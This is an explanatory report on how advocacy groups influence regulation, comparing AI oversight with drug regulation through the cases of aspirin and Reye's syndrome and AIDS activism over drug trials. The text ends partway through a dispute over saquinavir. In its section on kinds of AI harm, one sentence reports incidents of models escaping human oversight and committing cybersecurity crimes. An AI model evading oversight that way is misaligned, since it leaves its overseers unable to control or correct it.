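# What advocacy organizations can and cannot contribute to AI oversight

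## How advocacy organizations influence regulation, and what counts as an AI deployment harm

An advocacy organization is a non-profit body that campaigns for a group of people or a cause and has no regulatory power. Examples include consumer associations, civil liberties groups, newer groups that campaign on artificial intelligence (AI), and patient groups, which represent people who have a disease or were injured by a treatment. Funding for these organizations comes from members' dues, private donations, grants from foundations and governments, and sometimes the companies whose products they comment on.

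Advocacy organizations cannot demand a company's records, license a product or impose a fine, but they can ask others to do so. In September 2026, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and other groups signed a letter to the US Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government safety standards for advanced AI and mandatory independent audits of AI models. The groups could not order an audit themselves, since the power to do so would have to come from Congress.

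Even so, advocacy organizations have helped change the rules for drugs, medical devices and software. The ten cases below, five from medicine and five from software and AI, cover what the organizations contributed, what only a regulator, court or legislature could do, and who paid.

### Three routes to a binding rule

An organization without legal power gets binding results through people who have that power. It can gather evidence, help write standards, or go to court.

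Evidence gathering means collecting reports, test results or counts of harm that a regulator or court can use. It produces a binding result when an agency relies on the evidence to order, for example, a warning label or a recall. In medicine, much of this evidence consists of adverse event reports, which record that someone was harmed while using a product, whether or not the product caused the harm. A thousand reports of liver failure among people taking a drug may mean that the drug causes liver failure, or that many people who take it already had liver disease. To tell which, someone has to find out how many people took the drug and how many of them would have fallen ill anyway.

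A technical standard is a written specification for building, testing or documenting a product. Laws may refer to a standard, and it becomes binding when a law or a regulator requires companies to comply with it. Guidance is a regulator's published advice on how to meet a legal requirement, and it is normally not binding. Companies tend to follow it anyway, because a company that takes a different approach may have to persuade the regulator that its approach also satisfies the law.

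Advocacy organizations also publish recommendations, which can gain legal weight indirectly. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 documents of advice on responsible AI from 29 organizations, four of them civil society groups. Such documents are typically not binding. But the European Union's AI Act calls in very general terms for measures such as an inclusive design process, and the researchers expect companies to use the documents to fill in the missing detail and to have something to show an auditor.

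An organization could try to persuade companies directly instead of going through a regulator. Kallina and colleagues also surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten, and found that companies consult users and other interested parties mostly for commercial reasons, such as customer value and compliance with the law. Most of the respondents came from an online panel, so the result is only a rough indication. Still, compliance is one of those reasons, which suggests that persuasion works better when a rule supports it.

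Litigation produces a binding result when a judge awards damages or grants an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The plaintiff first needs standing, which means a sufficient stake in the case, usually an injury of their own. US federal courts require an actual or imminent injury that is traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a ruling could remedy. An organization can meet this test through an injured member, but not easily through its own disapproval. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that medical associations lacked standing to challenge the Food and Drug Administration for relaxing its rules on the abortion pill mifepristone. The court said that an organization cannot create an injury for itself by spending money to oppose a policy.

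Whichever route an organization takes, its usefulness depends partly on who pays for it. Industry capture occurs when an organization's positions come to follow the interests of the companies that fund it. This can happen without bribery. A patient group that depends on a drug maker's grants may campaign sincerely for patients but never address the drug's price. Researchers have tried to measure how large this effect is among pain patient groups that took money from opioid makers.

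### From harm to remedy

Between an injury and a remedy lie five steps:

1. A product or system hurts someone.
2. Somebody notices the harm.
3. Somebody establishes the cause.
4. An authority decides what must happen.
5. Somebody enforces the decision.

An advocacy organization can do a lot to get a harm noticed. It can also help establish the cause, though this usually requires scientists and often records that the organization has no right to see. Only a regulator, a court or a legislature can make a binding decision. The organization can then monitor whether people obey it and complain if they do not.

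An advocacy campaign that ends when a government adopts an AI framework may well end too early, because the framework may not be implemented. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compared how 135 countries govern AI, with data up to September 2025. Where a country had an active framework, it found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. Many of these frameworks are non-binding, so the figures don't measure how often governments neglect their own laws.

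In every case below, the same five steps help show where the organization acted and who had to act at the other steps.

### Four kinds of AI harm

An AI deployment harm is an injury or unfair treatment that an AI system causes while in use, as distinct from the risks of developing the system. Some of these harms need little outside help to be remedied, while others are never noticed, so it helps to distinguish four kinds.

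The plainest kind of AI deployment harm is a visible injury to a known person, and it is the kind most like an injury from a drug. Suppose a hospital's software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, a nurse gives it, and the patient collapses. The company can dispute the cause by blaming the nurse or the illness, but everybody knows who was harmed and when, the victim has standing, and there are medical records to argue over.

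Another kind of harm is a wrong decision about someone who may not know that an algorithm was involved. For example, a bank's model confuses a loan applicant with another customer who has defaulted, and the bank turns her down. She has no reason to suspect that a machine mixed them up. The AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the social effects of AI, stresses that the users of an AI system are often not the people it affects most. Employers, police forces, banks and healthcare providers use it on people with less power, often without telling them. Fewer than one country in five requires disclosure of the algorithmic systems that its own public bodies use, according to Adams and colleagues, and only 28 of the 135 countries have independent oversight bodies. Organizations will struggle to collect complaints from people who do not know they have grounds for one.

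A statistical harm is visible only across many cases. Suppose a hiring program passes 30% of male applicants on to an interview but only 27% of equally qualified women. Out of 10,000 women, 300 miss an interview they would have had at the men's rate. But the program rejects 7,300 women, and nothing distinguishes those 300 from the rest. Each of them could read her whole file and find no error. To detect the harm, someone has to compare thousands of applications, which the employer or the software company holds.

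The last kind is a harm that has not yet happened, such as a future attack in which someone uses an AI model to shut down a power grid. Strictly speaking, this is a risk rather than a harm, and part of it arises while companies are still developing a system. It belongs here because so much campaigning is about it. The groups that signed the letter ARI published wrote of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" from the most advanced systems. They had some evidence from incidents in which models had escaped human oversight and even committed cybersecurity crimes. Like near misses in aviation, such incidents are good grounds for concern, but they don't show how likely the catastrophe is, and there is not yet a victim of it who could go to court.

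### Drug regulation and the present rules for AI

Before selling a drug, a company must show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective, normally through clinical trials. Accelerated approval loosens this rule by letting a company sell a drug on early evidence while a later trial is still to come. After approval, the company must send the FDA the adverse event reports it receives. The drug sold in pharmacies is the same as the one tested in the trial, and a company that wants to change the formula has to go back to the agency.

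American law has no equivalent for AI in general. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced cyberattack and defence abilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. The arrangement does not cover a bank's loan model or an employer's hiring software, and people with complaints about those must rely on older law, such as discrimination law, or on state legislation.

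Advocacy organizations have very little ability to influence this arrangement. The tests that decide which models it covers are classified. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August and had still not published it in September. No one can sue over a failure to carry it out based on the order alone, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

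In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu would have federally funded research centres assess the models. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the models' developers. This is a sensible way to guard against capture, but it would do less about the secrecy.

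The newest commitments are also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which Liu wants to avoid.

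Congress has stronger measures before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalize what the administration already does. That may be a fair description of how companies behave under pressure from the White House, but it is wrong about the law, because the order expressly withholds authority for a licensing requirement. None of the three bills was law in early December 2026.

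The European Union's AI Act is binding, but important parts of it do not apply yet. Its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and its duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes. The amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a ban on "nudification" tools, which applies from December 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

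Those high-risk duties matter most for hidden and statistical harms. For stand-alone AI systems in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, they will start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to the National Law Review. The FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for AI inside products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, providers will have to monitor their systems after sale, much as drug companies do. The Commission no longer has to set a binding template for the monitoring plan, but it must issue guidance with a template by September 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe.

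### How far the comparison with the FDA holds

Many people who want stricter rules for AI take the FDA as their model. The agency already regulates AI in medical devices. By May 2024 it had allowed more than 800 devices that use AI onto the market, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval rules for the most advanced models.

The best argument for comparing AI regulation with drug regulation is how much the FDA adds to public knowledge. The AI Now Institute writes that before the FDA existed, the drug industry was largely opaque, much as the AI market is now. Today drug developers must give the agency large amounts of internal documentation. The FDA reworks it for public release and adds its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. It also keeps a public database of adverse events. A patient group that suspects a drug is causing harm can therefore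 check these records. It can also find allies among doctors, who have a professional duty to their patients, and among insurers and whistleblowers, who also catch problems the regulator missed.

A drug trial tests whether the drug works against an agreed endpoint, such as survival after five years. People have fought bitterly over the choice of endpoints, but the trial still has a definite question, which an AI test often lacks. Makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test, and a system that works in controlled conditions may fail in a real office or clinic. The developer can also alter the system after release, so that last year's test no longer describes the version in use. And an AI system usually reaches people without a doctor in between. An employer or a bank often chooses the system, with no obligation to act in the interest of the people it judges. AI Now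 concedes that documentation duties would make development more expensive, and that start-ups may worry about giving away information to larger rivals.

Most of these objections weaken the case for approval before sale much more than the case for reporting duties. Lawmakers don't need an agreed endpoint to require a company to tell a regulator when a user has come to harm, so reporting duties would be easier to carry over from drug regulation than approval before sale.

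Reports suit visible injuries, so they would not reach every harm. The woman whom the bank's model confused with a defaulter will not file one, and neither will the 300 people who missed their interviews. The useful rules for them are a duty to disclose that an algorithm took part in the decision and a right for outsiders to examine records in bulk. A report would come too late for catastrophic harms, so the case for approval in advance is strongest there, but that is also where it is hardest to say what a model would have to do to pass. Even *Certified Safe* recommends that preparatory work be under way before any regulator applies approval rules to frontier models.

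## Aspirin and Reye's syndrome: a charity sues to force a warning label

Reye's syndrome is a rare illness in which the brain swells and fat builds up in the liver. Almost all patients are children, and they usually fall ill while recovering from flu or chickenpox. Heavy vomiting comes first, then confusion, and in severe cases coma. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) found that 31% of the patients with a known outcome had died.

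Around 1980, parents and doctors routinely gave aspirin to feverish children. Public Citizen's Health Research Group, a consumer organization led by the physician Sidney Wolfe, petitioned and then sued for a warning on the bottle. Public Citizen accepts no money from companies or governments. State and federal scientists had published evidence linking aspirin to Reye's syndrome more than a year before the group's first petition, though a Los Angeles Times report, *'Agreement in Principle' Reached on Aspirin Label Telling of Reye's Syndrome*, credited the group with first drawing attention to the link.

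### The evidence against aspirin

Those scientists used case-control studies, in which researchers start with people who already have a disease (the cases), find similar people who do not have it (the controls), and ask what each group did beforehand. The method suits rare diseases such as Reye's syndrome, which affected about one child in 100,000 each year. Researchers who instead followed 100,000 healthy children for a year could expect to see only one case.

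The largest of the early studies came from Ohio's health department, and the federal Centers for Disease Control published the results in *Reye Syndrome* (November 1980). Interviewers asked parents which medicines their children had taken. The study compared children who had Reye's syndrome with controls from the same classrooms or neighbourhoods who had had a similar illness within a week of them. Of the 98 children with Reye's syndrome, 95 had taken salicylates, the family of drugs that includes aspirin, compared with 114 of the 160 controls.

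The odds that a child with Reye's syndrome had taken a salicylate were therefore 95 to 3, or about 32 to 1. For a control, they were 114 to 46, or about 2.5 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 13. After adjusting for fever, headache and sore throat, the researchers estimated that salicylates multiplied the risk by 11.3. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2.7 to 47.5, because only three of the children with Reye's syndrome had taken no salicylate.

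Most of the controls had also taken aspirin, and they recovered. No family could have worked out the cause from its own experience, and neither could a doctor who saw one case every few years. Although the injury was obvious, finding its cause required comparing cases with controls.

Smaller studies had similar results. *Reye's syndrome and salicylate use* (Starko, Ray and colleagues, 1980) found that all seven patients in Arizona had taken salicylates, compared with eight of 16 controls. In a second Michigan study, which matched children by how high their fever had been, all 12 cases and 13 of 29 controls had taken salicylates.

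Critics reasonably objected that parents of a child in a coma might remember the medicines they gave better than parents of a child who had flu. But better recall should have produced more reports of every medicine, and the Ohio cases had taken acetaminophen (paracetamol) only half as often as the controls. Critics also objected that children might have received more aspirin because they were sicker, but the association remained after matching and adjustment for fever.

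The hardest objection was that parents might have given aspirin for the first symptoms of Reye's syndrome itself. In March 1982, staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went to Ohio and copied the daily records of 64 cases. According to the FDA's later notice in the Federal Register (1982), the association between aspirin and Reye's syndrome held even when they counted only medicine from the first three days of the original illness and left out children who developed Reye's syndrome within four days.

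However, among children who had at least one symptom-free day between the two illnesses, the cases had not used significantly more salicylates than their controls. The excess was in children whose two illnesses ran together, as one would expect if some parents had been giving salicylates for symptoms of Reye's syndrome itself. But much of the contrast came from the controls: 76.5% of controls in one group had taken salicylates, compared with 58.3% in the other. The staff could find no reason for this difference and could not rule out chance. The aspirin makers therefore had a real argument about one analysis, but they had no good explanation for why four studies had found the same result.

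### A label proposed and withdrawn

The CDC advised parents to be cautious in 1980, and in November 1981 its outside consultants recommended avoiding salicylates, where possible, for children with chickenpox or presumed flu. Aspirin makers began to resist before the FDA had proposed anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Aspirin-Reye's Chronology* (1987) reports that on 14 January 1982, three representatives of the aspirin maker Schering-Plough visited the American Academy of Pediatrics hours before its newsletter went to press and threatened to sue over an item on Reye's syndrome. The academy's director pulled the item and sent an advisory the following month.

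On 11 February, Sidney Wolfe used an internal government memo to accuse the Reagan administration of delaying a public warning for more than two months under pressure from drug companies (*Statement by Sidney M. Wolfe, M.D*, 1982). His group petitioned the FDA for a warning label on 9 March. The FDA replied in April that it was still reviewing the data, and the group sued on 17 May.

For a few months the group seemed likely to win without the court's help. On 4 June Richard Schweiker, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, directed the FDA to require a label, and on 20 September he announced that he had signed a proposed rule. The rule then went to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviewed the costs of new regulations. The FDA estimated that the rule would impose $15–17 million in one-time costs and that consumers who switched to acetaminophen would at first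 spend an extra $40–60 million a year. The president of the Aspirin Foundation, the industry's association, took his objections to James Tozzi, an OMB official, who told the FDA that it had not made its case.

Schweiker withdrew the rule on 18 November and called for more research. On 28 December the FDA published a notice that it was "considering proposing" a label, which did not commit it to any action.

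Schweiker's stated reason was that the American Academy of Pediatrics had changed its position. In June the academy's committee on infectious diseases had concluded that aspirin probably contributed to Reye's syndrome. On 8 November the academy's executive board asked the government to delay labels until the evidence was more conclusive. Two days later a group called the Committee on the Care of Children wrote to President Reagan and other officials to oppose the label, and suggested that it had persuaded the academy. Schering-Plough and Sterling Drug, two of the largest aspirin manufacturers, funded the group, which presented itself as an organization of children's doctors and later claimed 1,200 pediatricians as members.

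The current and former chairmen of the academy's committee resigned from it in protest. The former chairman, Edward Mortimer, who had spent hundreds of hours on the question, wrote that the board had decided without properly examining the facts and had set a dangerous precedent by "responding to outside pressures". His letter is the best evidence that the lobbying worked, though the board may also have had honest doubts about the studies.

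Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn (1992) write in *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use* that the committee was formed to counteract the warning campaign. This was not quite industry capture, since there had been no independent organization to capture. The committee used much the same methods as Public Citizen, petitioning the FDA, writing to broadcasters and suing in Boston to stop the government's publicity, though it later dropped the case. In the autumn of 1983 its lobbying and threats of lawsuits helped persuade the department to leave in a warehouse about half a million pamphlets meant for supermarkets.

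### What the court could order

Public Citizen's suit relied on two statutes. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is "misbranded" if its label lacks adequate warnings against uses that may endanger health, and companies may not sell misbranded drugs. The Administrative Procedure Act directs courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The group argued that, given the evidence, aspirin was already misbranded, so the FDA had a duty to require a warning without further delay.

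The district court ruled for the FDA in March 1983. The group appealed, and on 27 July 1984 a federal appeals court in Washington gave it part of what it wanted. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Commissioner, Food & Drug Administration* (1984), Judge J. Skelly Wright refused to decide whether aspirin was misbranded, because that depended on the strength of the medical evidence, which Congress had left to the FDA to judge first. The court also could not hold the government to its September 1982 position, because the department had never published the proposed rule and had since abandoned it.

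A judge can decide whether an agency is taking too long without settling the science, by considering the harm the delay does, the agency's reasons for it and the purpose of the statute. Wright, quoting an earlier case, wrote that delay is "less tolerable when human lives are at stake". He thought the record strongly suggested the FDA was too slow, and he found the signs of industry pressure "particularly troubling". But he left the district court to decide whether the delay was unreasonable, and that court had not yet examined the agency's reasons. If it found unreasonable delay, it could order the FDA to start writing a rule at once and to report on its progress.

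The court could therefore order the FDA to decide whether to require a warning, but it could not write the label itself. The FDA could have complied by deciding, with reasons, that no warning was needed. Public Citizen could then have challenged those reasons, and a court could have told the agency to act or explain itself better.

Wright acknowledged that the doctrines that keep judges out of unfinished agency business protect agencies and regulated companies but "do not accommodate the interests" of the people whom a regulation would protect. A company can often challenge a finished rule before the agency enforces it, while parents waiting for a rule can challenge only the delay.

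### Voluntary labels, then a rule

New evidence probably did more than the ruling to bring about the label. The Public Health Service had designed another study to answer the objections to the first four, and ran a pilot between February and May 1984. The odds ratio was 16.1, and none of the suspected biases could explain it. On 9 January 1985 Schweiker's successor, Margaret Heckler, cited the preliminary data and asked manufacturers to add warnings voluntarily. Soumerai and colleagues also think the pilot study partly explains why the industry softened its position.

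The voluntary warnings were inconsistent. Schering-Plough named Reye's syndrome on its labels, but members of the Aspirin Foundation only told parents to consult a doctor. The Health Research Group helped again by checking whether aspirin with warning labels had reached stores. It telephoned 53 drugstores in 31 states and told Congress in March 1985 that none had any. By early November, according to the FDA, 68% of the children's aspirin on the shelves had a warning label.

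Public interest groups and several senators kept up the pressure, and Heckler approved a compulsory label that November. The FDA published the final rule on 7 March 1986 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Labeling of drug preparations containing salicylates*, 2004). It took effect on 5 June, more than four years after the group's petition (*Reye's Syndrome warning*, in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet). The rule was temporary at first, and the FDA made it permanent in June 1988.

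### How much the label mattered

By then Reye's syndrome had become far rarer. Belay and colleagues counted 555 reported cases in 1980, no more than 36 in any year from 1987 and no more than two a year from 1994 to 1997. The table adds figures, some of them provisional, from the CDC's annual reports, beginning with *National Reye Syndrome Surveillance* for 1982 and 1983. Each surveillance year starts the previous December so that it covers a whole winter.

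| Year | Reported cases | Events |
|---|---:|---|
| 1980 | 555 | CDC warning in November, as the year was ending |
| 1982 | 222 | Surgeon General's advisory in June |
| 1983 | 191 | No label, but publicity continues |
| 1984 | 190 | Pilot study; appeals court ruling |
| 1985 | 91 | Voluntary labels appear during the year |
| 1986 | 101 | Compulsory label from June |
| 1987 | 36 | First full year of the compulsory label |
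| 1988 | 20 | Rule made permanent |

Most of the fall in cases came before the label became compulsory. Part of the early drop may be due to changes in the flu, because Reye's syndrome was about twice as common in years dominated by influenza B or by one strain of influenza A, and 1980 was an influenza B year. But 1986 was also an influenza B year, and the CDC's *Reye Syndrome Surveillance* for that year reported less than half as many cases as the previous low for an influenza B year. Cases cluster between December and April, so most of the 1986 season was over before the rule took effect.

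Even the voluntary labels came too late to explain much of the halving of cases in 1985. If Wolfe's survey was roughly right, hardly any aspirin carried a warning that winter. The compulsory label may well have contributed to the further fall from 101 cases to 36, and a label still reaches new parents after newspapers stop covering the risk.

Soumerai and colleagues credit the early decline mainly to news coverage and medical journals. Articles on aspirin and Reye's syndrome in four national newspapers and in magazines went from almost none in 1980 to more than 30 in 1982. Many covered the fight over the label and, in doing so, informed parents of the danger. The petition and lawsuit may therefore have saved more children through the news than through the court, though there is no way to separate Public Citizen's share from that of the CDC and the Surgeon General.

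Better diagnosis could instead explain the decline in reported cases, because several inherited metabolic disorders look like Reye's syndrome and doctors became better at recognizing them in the 1980s. The FDA's *Labeling for Oral and Rectal Over-the-Counter Drug Products Containing Aspirin and Nonaspirin* (2003), the rule that strengthened the warning, discusses a review of 26 surviving Australian patients, 18 of whom turned out to have had something else. The FDA did not think such misdiagnoses accounted for the disease. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because reported cases declined in the British Isles after a warning there in June 1986, several years later than in the United States.

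*Testimony of Sidney M. Wolfe, M.D*, from March 1985, reports more than 610 cases and 175 deaths since early 1982. Labels could not have prevented all of them, even without the delay. The rule that Schweiker signed in September 1982 was only a proposal, so labels would hardly have reached the shops before 1983. The annual counts for 1983 to 1985 add up to 472 cases, or roughly 150 deaths at a fatality rate of 31%. If labels had prevented a third of those cases, they would have saved about 50 children. The true fraction is unknown and may have been smaller, since many parents had already heard the news.

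### Why the suit was possible

State health departments had interviewed the families, the FDA had checked the records, and the government was already telling doctors and parents to be careful. Public Citizen therefore did not need to prove that aspirin was dangerous or get documents from Schering-Plough. It could cite the government's own statements and ask why aspirin bottles did not carry the same advice.

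The demand was also simple. It concerned one kind of product with a printed label, so companies could comply without redesigning anything. Parents who heeded the warning could buy acetaminophen from the same shelf.

Most importantly, the FDA already had the power to require the warning and a duty to keep misbranded drugs off the market. A claim of unreasonable delay requires an agency that is supposed to act. The closest AI equivalent is software that the FDA regulates as a medical device. Most other AI systems in the United States have no such agency, and Public Citizen's 2026 suit over advanced AI is against the companies themselves. An organization that suspected that a hiring program was biased would also lack evidence like Ohio's interviews to put in a petition.

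## AIDS activists and the rules for drug trials

A few years after Public Citizen sued the FDA for being slow to restrict a drug, people with AIDS accused it of being slow to approve drugs. They had little time to wait, since a person diagnosed with AIDS in the 1980s lived about three years on average.

A company had to test a new drug in three phases. Phase I looks for a safe dose in a small number of people. Phase II tests whether the drug works, usually against a placebo or an older drug, and Phase III repeats the test on a larger scale. AZT, the first drug approved against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, went through testing unusually fast. As the sociologist Steven Epstein recounts in *Impure Science* (1996), 19 of the 137 patients on placebo in its Phase II trial died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The researchers stopped the trial early, and in March 1987 the FDA approved AZT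 without a Phase III trial.

But AZT cost $8,000 to $10,000 a year, and about a quarter of the patients who took it in the trial became anemic. Anyone who could not tolerate it had no other approved drug. The main legal way to get an experimental one was to join a trial, which might assign the patient to a placebo or forbid the medicines that prevented a deadly pneumonia. Some patients bribed their way into trials, mixed their pills with other participants' to share the risk of a placebo, or dropped out when they found they were on one.

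In 1987 activists in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP. On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 demonstrators from around the country surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Some lay on the ground under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". They demanded:

- access to drugs as soon as Phase I trials had shown them to be safe and theoretically effective
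- an end to placebo trials
- permission for trial participants to take medicines that prevent infections
- places in trials for women, people of color and drug users
- insurance coverage for experimental treatment

ACT UP wanted the FDA to keep testing drugs. One activist, quoted in WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), said the group was "simply asking the FDA to do it quicker". According to The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*, the activists also argued that the agency could meet many of their demands at once under existing law.

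### Learning how trials work

Few of the activists had scientific training. Mark Harrington, who became a leader of the New York chapter's treatment committee, had studied German critical theory and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, who had worked as a pharmaceutical chemist for twenty years, taught the new recruits.

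In June 1989 the New York chapter took its own research program, *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, to the international AIDS conference in Montreal. The agenda set out twelve principles for drug testing, demanded full voting seats on every committee that ran the government's AIDS trials, and called placebo trials "a medically-sanctioned form of Russian roulette". Susan Ellenberg, the chief biostatistician for those trials, picked up a copy. She disagreed with much of it but found other parts so sensible that she wondered why the government was not already following them. She then invited activists to join a working group of government statisticians.

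The activists knew why trials were failing to find patients. At one New York site, researchers testing the drug ddI had screened 150 people with AIDS and found only three eligible, because investigators routinely excluded people who took other medicines. The statisticians, who had long thought such rules too narrow, taught the activists in return why a placebo is sometimes the quickest way to a useful answer. Jim Eigo of ACT UP had once seen no need for placebos, but by 1991 he accepted them in short trials that could settle an important question.

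Some patients and doctors ran trials themselves. In 1987 activists asked Anthony Fauci, who headed the federal institute in charge of AIDS trials, to recommend inhaled pentamidine for preventing pneumonia. He refused because there were no data on whether it worked. Community groups in New York and San Francisco then tested it, and in 1989 the FDA approved it based on their results. Epstein writes that the agency had never before approved a drug solely on data from community-based research.

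The committee seats took longer, because many researchers did not want activists in their meetings. Activists campaigned for a year, including at a May 1990 protest at the National Institutes of Health where 82 people were arrested. Fauci then opened all the meetings of the government's trial network, and 22 community representatives each got a regular seat on one of its committees. The FDA followed, appointing its first patient representative to an advisory committee by 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*.

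Expertise also divided the movement. The activists who could talk to scientists as equals were mostly educated white men. Some women in ACT UP, who had struggled to get any meetings with officials, proposed a six-month moratorium on them. The core of the New York treatment committee left to found a smaller organization, the Treatment Action Group (TAG). Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, later admitted, "I never represented 'people with AIDS.' I represented activists."

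### How the rules changed

Eight days after the Rockville protest, the FDA announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. Approval usually took three to seven years, and the new procedures could shorten that by a third to a half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*. If a drug did well in early tests, the agency could let the company skip the last phase, as it had with AZT. The agency published the change as an interim rule (1988), which took effect immediately. The protest can't have been the origin of the rule, because eight days is too short to write a federal regulation, but activists had been pressing the agency since the previous year.

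The next change gave patients access to drugs outside trials. Under the "parallel track", which Eigo and other New York activists devised, while a trial continued, the company would give the drug free to people who could not join it. A statement by 15 AIDS organizations in August 1989 listed who should qualify, including people who could not tolerate the standard treatment, lived too far from a trial or were too sick to take part.

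Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral drug division, had warned that early access to unproven drugs could slow or halt the trials, since patients who could get a drug anyway had less reason to enroll. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a San Francisco treatment group, replied that forcing patients into trials was already ruining the data, because desperate people cheated. He argued that volunteers with another source of the drug would be more likely to follow the rules. Fauci had shared Cooper's worry but changed his mind, and in June 1989 he backed the parallel track, with ddI as the first candidate.

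The parallel track depended on companies that were willing and able to give drugs away. Activists, especially in San Francisco, therefore proposed letting companies sell a drug before the final evidence was in. In April 1992 the FDA adopted this idea as accelerated approval, which works as follows:

1. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about.
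2. The FDA lets the company sell the drug.
3. The company carries out further trials to find out whether patients really benefit.
4. If they don't, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

Activists had called this "conditional approval". The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, avoided the term because he feared insurers would refuse to pay for conditionally approved drugs. In June 1992 the agency used the procedure to approve ddC, a drug similar to AZT, for use with AZT.

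### CD4 counts and the Concorde trial

For AIDS drugs, the surrogate endpoint was the number of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV depletes. A healthy person has more than about 800 per cubic millimetre of blood, and the infections typical of AIDS usually set in below 200. A trial that measures CD4 cells can finish in months, while one that counts deaths has to continue until enough participants have died.

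People with fewer CD4 cells were known to be closer to death, but Ellenberg pointed out that this did not prove that a drug that raised the count would postpone death. A high fever may be a sign of a serious infection, but aspirin can lower the fever without treating the infection. In heart medicine, drugs that improved the accepted measure of irregular heartbeat had tripled the risk of sudden cardiac death.

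The first test went well. The FDA approved ddI in 1991 largely on CD4 counts, and a trial completed the following year confirmed that patients benefited. The researchers finished the trial even though some of the agency's advisers had feared the approval would stop them.

Concorde was a large trial of AZT in Britain, Ireland and France among people who had HIV but no symptoms. An American trial had stopped in 1989, after following participants for an average of 55 weeks, because AZT delayed the onset of AIDS. The Concorde researchers thought that was too short and continued their own trial. They gave AZT immediately to 877 people and gave another 872 a placebo until symptoms appeared. In April 1993 they reported that the immediate group had higher CD4 counts but had not lived longer. After three years, 92% of the immediate group were alive, compared with 93% of the deferred group.

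American critics objected that 282 people in the deferred group had switched to AZT before they had symptoms, which made the two groups more alike and could have hidden a benefit. This is a fair reason not to treat Concorde as conclusive about early AZT. It is a weaker defense of CD4 counts as a measure of whether the drug works, because the groups still differed in CD4 counts despite the switching, but not in health. AZT may well have helped for a while, until the virus became resistant. If so, the rise in CD4 cells reflected a real benefit that was too brief to lengthen anyone's life.

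Two months later, results came out for the combination that the FDA had approved based on CD4 counts. CD4 counts rose more in patients taking AZT and ddC together than in patients taking either drug alone. But 39% of patients on the combination became seriously ill or died, compared with 42% on AZT alone and 43% on ddC alone, and these differences could easily have been due to chance.

### The saquinavir dispute

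In 1994 the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche was preparing to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir. The drug was a protease inhibitor, one of a new class of drugs that block a different step in HIV's reproduction than AZT does. On 16 June, four members of TAG and four people from other AIDS organizations wrote to Kessler urging him not to invite the application yet.

Their *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) argued that nobody had tested CD4 counts as a surrogate endpoint for protease inhibitors. It also argued that once saquinavir was on sale, researchers would feel obliged to compare every later drug in the class with it, even though nobody knew whether it worked. The letter accused Roche of breaking its promise to carry out large follow-up studies of ddC, another Roche drug. If Roche had broken that promise, the activists had little reason to trust it again.

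They proposed a large, simple trial of two doses of saquinavir against a placebo. Participants could also take any of the older drugs, and people who had run out of treatments would get saquinavir through a separate program. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* said the trial would enroll 18,000 people and last two to five years, though Epstein mentions a figure of up to 5,000 participants.

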